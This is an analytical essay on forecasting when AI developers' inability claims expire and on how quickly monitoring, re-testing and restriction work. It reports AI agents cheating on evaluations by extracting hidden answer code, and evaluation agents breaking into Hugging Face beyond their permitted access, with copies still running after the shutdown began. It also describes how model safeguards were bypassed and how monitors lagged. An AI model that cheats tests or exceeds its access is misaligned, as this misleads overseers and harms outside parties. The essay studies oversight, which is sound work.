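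## Whether trends can date the end of an inability claim

A developer that cannot recall its model would like to know in advance when its inability claim will become false, and a developer that hosts its model could also use that date to decide when to re-test. AI capabilities have followed fairly regular trends for several years, and the EU Code requires companies to estimate when they will have a model above the risk tiers they have already reached. But most published trends do not measure what happens to a model whose weights stay the same.

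### Which claim each trend can date

For Model X, the relevant trend is how much more capability people get out of the same weights as their methods improve. Measuring it would require retesting an old model every few months with the best scaffold available at the time. Most studies of scaffolds and inference compute instead compare two set-ups at about the same date, so they measure how large a gain is but not how quickly gains arrive.

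Forecasters usually plot the scores of successive models. They can use that trend to estimate when a claim about models a company hasn't built yet will stop being true, such as Google DeepMind's claim that its scheming case would cover immediate successors for four months. They cannot use it to estimate when the claim about Model X will stop being true, because if Model X's successor scores 45% next spring, the gain may come partly from new training that Model X lacks. Even with the successor's new scaffolds, Model X may still score 25%.

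The trend in the best open-weight models can be used to estimate when a claim about what anyone could do with freely available AI will stop being true. Suppose the best closed model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability in March. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, the gap AISI estimated, one of them should reach that level between July and October. Attackers might reach it sooner by using more computation. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that used extra inference compute to make a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

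### Time horizons and the expiry formula

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs a scale that isn't capped at 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposes one called the 50% time horizon. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, in typical human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, and a model with a two-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks that take people two hours.

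Suppose horizons double every *d* months (*d* was the interval between tests in earlier formulas). If the present horizon is *h*₀ and the dangerous one is *h*_T, the number of months until the claim expires is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*h*_T / *h*₀)

Going from 2 hours to 16 hours takes three doublings, which is 12 months if each takes 4 months and 21 months if each takes 7. The table shows how the estimate changes when one or more of the inputs are wrong.

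| Doubling time | Present horizon | Dangerous horizon | Months to expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 16 hours | 12 |
| 7 months | 2 hours | 16 hours | 21 |
| 4 months | 4 hours | 16 hours | 8 |
| 4 months | 2 hours | 8 hours | 8 |
| 4 months | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 |
| 7 months | 1 hour | 32 hours | 35 |

If *n* is the number of doublings, and the errors in *d* and *n* are independent, the standard error of the expiry date is roughly

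√(*n*²σ_d² + *d*²σ_n²)

If the error is 1 month in the doubling time and half a doubling in each of the two horizons, the combined error is about 4 months. The developer could expect its claim to last 12 months, with a 10% chance that it would last less than 7.

The dangerous horizon is probably the hardest input to choose. It is tempting to set it to the length of the attack, so that if a professional would need 16 hours to break into a power company, the danger begins at 16 hours. But a model sometimes completes tasks much longer than its horizon. On a typical curve of this kind, a model with a horizon *h* completes a task of length ℓ with probability

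1 / (1 + (ℓ / *h*)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls. If β is 1, a model with a 4-hour horizon completes a 16-hour task 20% of the time, and an attacker who can make five independent attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success. For such an attacker the claim has expired two doublings early.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the 12 months become just under 10.

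### How well past forecasts have done

METR's 2025 paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, at around 50 minutes. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, covered only newer models and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. It also described a scenario in which growth slowed to the old rate by the end of 2026.

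For sixteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seven-month trend predicts a horizon of about 4 hours, and the 3.5-month trend predicts about 20 hours. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and measured 11.3 hours by its standard method, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. That implies a doubling time of a little over 4 months. A developer that had used the seven-month trend to estimate when its inability claim would expire would have greatly overestimated how long the claim would hold.

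But the 11.3-hour estimate is doubtful, because METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure. If it counted the cheating as success, the horizon would exceed 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. If it discarded those attempts, the estimate would be 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

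Suppose a developer set the dangerous horizon at 160 hours, or four working weeks, and assumed a 4-month doubling time. Starting from 11.3 hours, the claim would hold for another 15 months. Starting from 71 hours, it would hold for less than 5, and at 270 hours it would already have expired. How cheating is scored matters more here than any plausible error in the doubling time.

METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement was reasonable, but METR used the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested the trend. If a model did jump well above the trend, evaluators could use the same reasoning to dismiss the evidence.

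The problem seems to be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. AISI has met a similar limit with its narrow cyber suite. The best models almost always complete even the 12-hour tasks, which shows only that their horizon is at least 12 hours. Using a minimum for *h*₀ in the formula gives the maximum time left, but a developer defending an inability claim needs the minimum time left.

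In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores, using 38 models. They fitted each method to some of the models and checked its predictions for later ones. They then used a model's release date to predict its general ability, and its general ability to predict its score. For the start of 2026, they forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, of 87% for the best agents and 54% for models with little elicitation. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was a few points too optimistic. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts matters more for an inability claim, because it means that the date on which models reach a given score depends heavily on who does the elicitation.

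Most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

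These forecasts covered much more than dangerous capabilities, and forecasters who have underestimated progress may now overcorrect. Still, the errors are a reason to set a claim's expiry date earlier than the central estimate. Underestimating progress leaves a false claim in force, while overestimating it leads the developer to run an unnecessary test.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

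Anthropic has withdrawn an inability claim on the basis of a forecast. It had claimed that its models did not yet speed up its research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. The worry is that AI that helps build its successors could make capabilities advance faster than people can test them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

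Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the policy that took effect in July, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic.

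In August, Anthropic's next risk report kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Reading It For The Cybers*, a blog commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the company less confident than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

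METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

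### METR's independent assessment

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a separate assessment based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

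The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

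METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

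The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, long before coding agents could have helped much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company may therefore have had a single speed-up from the same training method, with Anthropic's arriving later. If so, the observed doubling would still stand, but the condition that AI caused it would be in doubt.

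A change of leader can look like acceleration, as AI companies' revenue shows. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. A trend line through the best model at each date can steepen for the same reason.

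A single large jump can have a similar effect. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview's jump above the trend might be temporary if Anthropic used an unusual amount of computation to train it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. METR's data on newer, unreleased models count against a jump alone. A jump makes the expiry date earlier once, while a steeper slope shortens the time left on every later claim.

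Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, and her arithmetic also shows why the choice of indicator matters. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by efficiency improvements. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If that compute matters as much as their labour, AI has to multiply the labour by the square of the efficiency speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the labour multiplier to roughly 10 to allow for the easiest ideas running out first.

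Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, overall progress could have only doubled under Cotra's assumptions. A company that set its limit using staff productivity would need a very different number from one that used the capabilities index.

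### Withdrawing a claim on a forecast

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

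Because the policy used the word "expect", the company could act on a forecast without first settling which baseline to use. METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, and the policy compares the present with the *fastest* sustained rate of the past, whereas METR used a period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the policy had required an observed doubling, the company could have defended its claim for months while people argued about the baseline.

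It is less clear that Anthropic acted early. If METR is right that the July models may have crossed the threshold, the claim could have been false for almost four months before the announcement. In August the company already estimated its speed-up at just below 2. Unless it expected the acceleration to level off or thought its estimate was much too high, it had good reason to apply the "expect" condition then. A rule that permits early withdrawal does not ensure that the company withdraws early, and the company can also use "we expect" to soften an admission that something has already happened.

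Outside forecasts would not have prompted an earlier review of the claim. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump and no lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made the acceleration clearer, and only Anthropic could decide to share them.

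Under a stricter rule, the developer would publish its estimate of the chance that a claim will become false before the next assessment. It could promise to withdraw the claim once that chance reaches, say, 10%. Outsiders could then score the forecasts as Todd did, and would notice if the developer's estimates stayed at 9%, just below the threshold. The developer would sometimes withdraw a claim that would have stayed true, and the right threshold depends on how harmful that is compared with a claim that has become false without anyone noticing.

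Anthropic could at least draw a trend line through a long series of its own models. The developer of Model X has only one model, so it would have to build its series from re-tests. If the best scores at release, three months and six months are 25%, 27% and 29%, a straight line through them reaches the danger level of 40% about 16 months after the last test. But a single good scaffold could end the claim much sooner.

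## Whether watching can make up for a thin margin

A developer that can't predict when its claim will fail may still be able to react in time. Monitoring can make up for a thin margin below the danger level only if an indicator changes before anyone is harmed and somebody notices the change. The developer then has to re-test the model quickly and respond in a way that ends the exposure, for example by removing the tool that made the model dangerous.

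### The timing inequality

Let *M* be the margin in percentage points, *g* the number of points lost each month, and *D* the total delay in months from the first signal to the moment a restriction takes effect. If the signal appears as soon as the margin starts to shrink, the claim stays true throughout as long as

*M* / *g* > *D*

If the signal appears late, the lag has to be added to *D*. This is the earlier rule for scheduled tests, except that a signal, rather than the calendar, prompts the re-test.

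Model X has a margin of 15 points. If it loses a steady 2.5 points a month, the margin lasts 6 months. A 4-month delay uses up 10 points and leaves 5, so the claim still holds. A 5-point margin would last only 2 months. Each month the developer cuts from the delay saves 2.5 points of margin, so fast monitoring can make up for a thin margin when losses are slow and steady.

It can't do so against a large jump. One new scaffold worth 18 points takes Model X from 25% to 43%, and the claim is false on the day the scaffold appears, however quickly the developer responds. If *J* is the largest sudden gain the developer wants to survive, the condition becomes

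*M* > *J* + *gD*

Monitoring reduces only the part of the required margin that comes from the delay. With an 8-point jump and a 4-month delay, Model X needs a margin of more than 18 points but has 15. Cutting the delay to 2 months lowers the requirement to more than 13. Barnett and Thiergart describe how monitoring can fail because evaluations are too infrequent and the danger arrives between two tests, or because there is no warning period at all.

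Even after a large jump, monitoring limits how long the claim is false. Suppose the 18-point scaffold appears at a random time during a year of use. Without monitoring, the claim is false for 6 months on average. Monitoring with a 4-month delay reduces this to about 3.3 months, and with a two-week delay to about two weeks. Whether that prevents harm depends on how quickly the attacker can act. An amateur who needs several weeks to plan a break-in might lose access to the model before finishing, but an autonomous agent might need only hours.

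### How soon better scaffolds arrive

The largest gains can come very early. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Poetiq announced its 23-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 before the end of the month. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, the better scaffold appeared about two months after the original benchmark.

These are famous successes, so the typical model probably gains less. Nobody seems to have measured how long the best scaffold usually takes to appear after a release. But these cases suggest that gains come faster than a steady 2.5 points a month in the first few weeks, when many people are trying a new model at once. A developer that re-tests every three months should probably run the first re-test after two or three weeks.

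### How long noticing and stopping took in July 2026

The best-documented delays occurred at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first gained unauthorised access to the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what was happening. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, 54 days after the first access and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

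OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents went from running code on one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. Monitoring that takes eight weeks to notice a problem is too slow to stop them. Goemans and colleagues flagged this problem as defeater D2.1.

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on the day of the alert. It reported that it had shut down the family of internal models by 23 July, then found another copy and shut that down on 29 July. Even on its own servers, the company took ten days to find every copy.

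All this happened in internal tests with reduced safeguards, so it is evidence about timing, not about how customers use a model. Monitoring should have been easier here in one respect, because OpenAI could read everything its agents wrote, whereas it can't see a scaffold on a customer's computer. But it hadn't applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

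### The suspension of Fable 5

The fastest restriction of a released model followed a government order. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then got around its safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

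During those 18 days, Anthropic reviewed the report, tested other models and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

The table puts these delays beside others from earlier in the evidence.

| Stage | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Unauthorised internet access by OpenAI's agents | 54 days |
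| Re-testing | Review of the Fable 5 report | 18 days |
| Re-testing | OpenAI's decision that Astra was at the Critical level | 25 days |
| Re-testing | Outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case | 3 months |
| Restricting | Fable 5, after the government's order | Immediate |
| Restricting | OpenAI's internal models, after the alert | 4–10 days |

Suppose Model X's developer took 54 days to notice a problem, 25 to re-test and 10 to restrict every copy. At 2.5 points a month, the margin would shrink by about 7 points over those 89 days. If the developer instead noticed within an hour, re-tested in 18 days and suspended the model at once, the margin would shrink by about 1.5 points. A 15-point margin would cover either loss, but a 5-point margin would cover only the second. Neither total includes the time before an indicator moves, which has no limit if the scaffold stays private.

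### Has anyone reversed a capability finding?

There seems to be no public case of a developer restricting, re-rating or withdrawing a released model because later evidence showed it had a dangerous capability after all, though a few cases come close.

Fable 5 is the closest case to a withdrawal, but nobody had claimed that the underlying model couldn't hack. Its release relied on safeguards, and the Amazon report described a way around them. When Anthropic re-tested the exploit, every model it tried could write it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that the exploit didn't require unusual capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though others can repeat the test on the public models.

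GPT-5.6 is the closest case to an overturned finding. When OpenAI released it on 9 July, it reported that the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, had been unable in testing to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, as part of its case that they were below the Critical level. By 13 July, GPT-5.6 Sol agents had joined the break-in at Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), several outside experts argue that the models involved appeared to have reached Critical. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also noted that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that the ones used might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating, though it had said it would take its findings through its Preparedness Framework.

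The case against GPT-5.6 is weaker than it first looks because the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system blocked its attempts to go further. The agents could also use discoveries that other agents had posted on a shared message board. This suggests that OpenAI's finding might not hold when Sol works with a stronger model, which is a serious gap, but it doesn't show that Sol could have carried out the whole attack alone.

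OpenAI did not raise the rating in the weeks that followed. On 10 August it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it also rated High, to people who defend computer systems. In tests, that version responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 1.5% for Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk for biology in summer 2025. It says OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after release. Without OpenAI's reasons, it is hard to tell whether new evidence justified the change.

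The lack of precedents could mean that capability findings are rarely wrong. It could also mean that developers seldom re-test old models, or that they replace a model before anyone establishes whether the finding was right. A new version can draw attention away from an old one that is still in use. OpenAI gave ChatGPT an updated Sol four weeks after the first one, while people using its coding tool Codex stayed on the July version, according to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

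### Commercial pressure

Developers have accepted large setbacks before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). But GPT-5.6 remained available throughout, and the incentive against withdrawing a model (defeater D2.2) is strongest when people already use it.

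Competition adds to the pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Restrictions can also reduce safety. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* warned that the shutdown could backfire, since the same tools help both attackers and defenders. A developer can honestly believe that withdrawing a model would do more harm than good, and will believe it more easily when withdrawal is expensive.

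Smaller responses are easier to take quickly. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, although the new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. If extra computation had taken Model X past 40%, its developer could cap the tokens per task to bring the score back down. That would make the inability claim true again, which a classifier would not do because it leaves the underlying ability in place. Neither response works once the weights are published.

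### Late follow-up in drug approval

Medical regulators have long approved some products on limited evidence and checked them later. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions if they improve a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. The substitute measure plays much the same role as a proxy task.

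Follow-up is often late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals through 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104, about a third, had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. The share that ran late at some point may be higher, because some of the completed trials may also have finished late.

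Bad results don't always lead to quick action either. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit eight years later, in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the approval ended only in 2023, four years after the trial result.

AI re-tests should be much faster than drug trials, which have to wait for patient outcomes, since a developer can run 100 hacking tasks in days. But a model's abilities can grow during a delay, while a drug's effects stay the same. Drug follow-up also ran late even though the FDA can legally demand a trial and withdraw the drug. An AI developer that sets its own deadlines has less outside pressure to meet them.

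In 2022, Congress responded to the delays by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval. An AI developer could similarly book computing time and outside reviewers for its first two re-tests before it releases the model. It could also decide in advance which score would lead to which restriction, rather than start that argument after a bad result.

### What each view can make of this

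People who favour monitoring can point out that the long delays were mostly organisational. Somebody at OpenAI saw a warning in May, and the company had a monitor that it wasn't using. When Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5, it did so at once. If developers could reliably notice problems within hours and re-test in under three weeks, steady losses would amount to only a point or two for Model X. This view also doesn't have to rely on monitoring alone. Redwood Research, which proposed the repeated tests, also assumes a safety margin to allow for imperfect elicitation.

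Those who would build in a wide margin care most about the sudden jumps. A 23-point gain would have made a claim false however quickly anyone responded, and a private scaffold gives no signal to respond to. But to stay under the threshold after a 23-point gain, Model X would have to start below 17%, before allowing for any steady loss of margin. Many useful models, including Model X, would fail that test, even though most of them would never gain that much from one scaffold.

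People who doubt that tests can support an inability claim for long can cite the dispute over GPT-5.6. Its developer reported that the model couldn't complete a certain kind of attack, and within days its agents had taken part in one. A month later, experts and the company still hadn't agreed on what that meant for the rating. If evidence this striking doesn't settle the matter, a company is unlikely to withdraw a popular product over a few extra points on a test suite. It would be safer to have protections in place from the start. Fable 5 shows that those protections need watching too, since the government acted on a reported bypass three days after its release. But Anthropic could patch that bypass and keep the model, whereas the developer of a model with no safeguards would have had to build them first.
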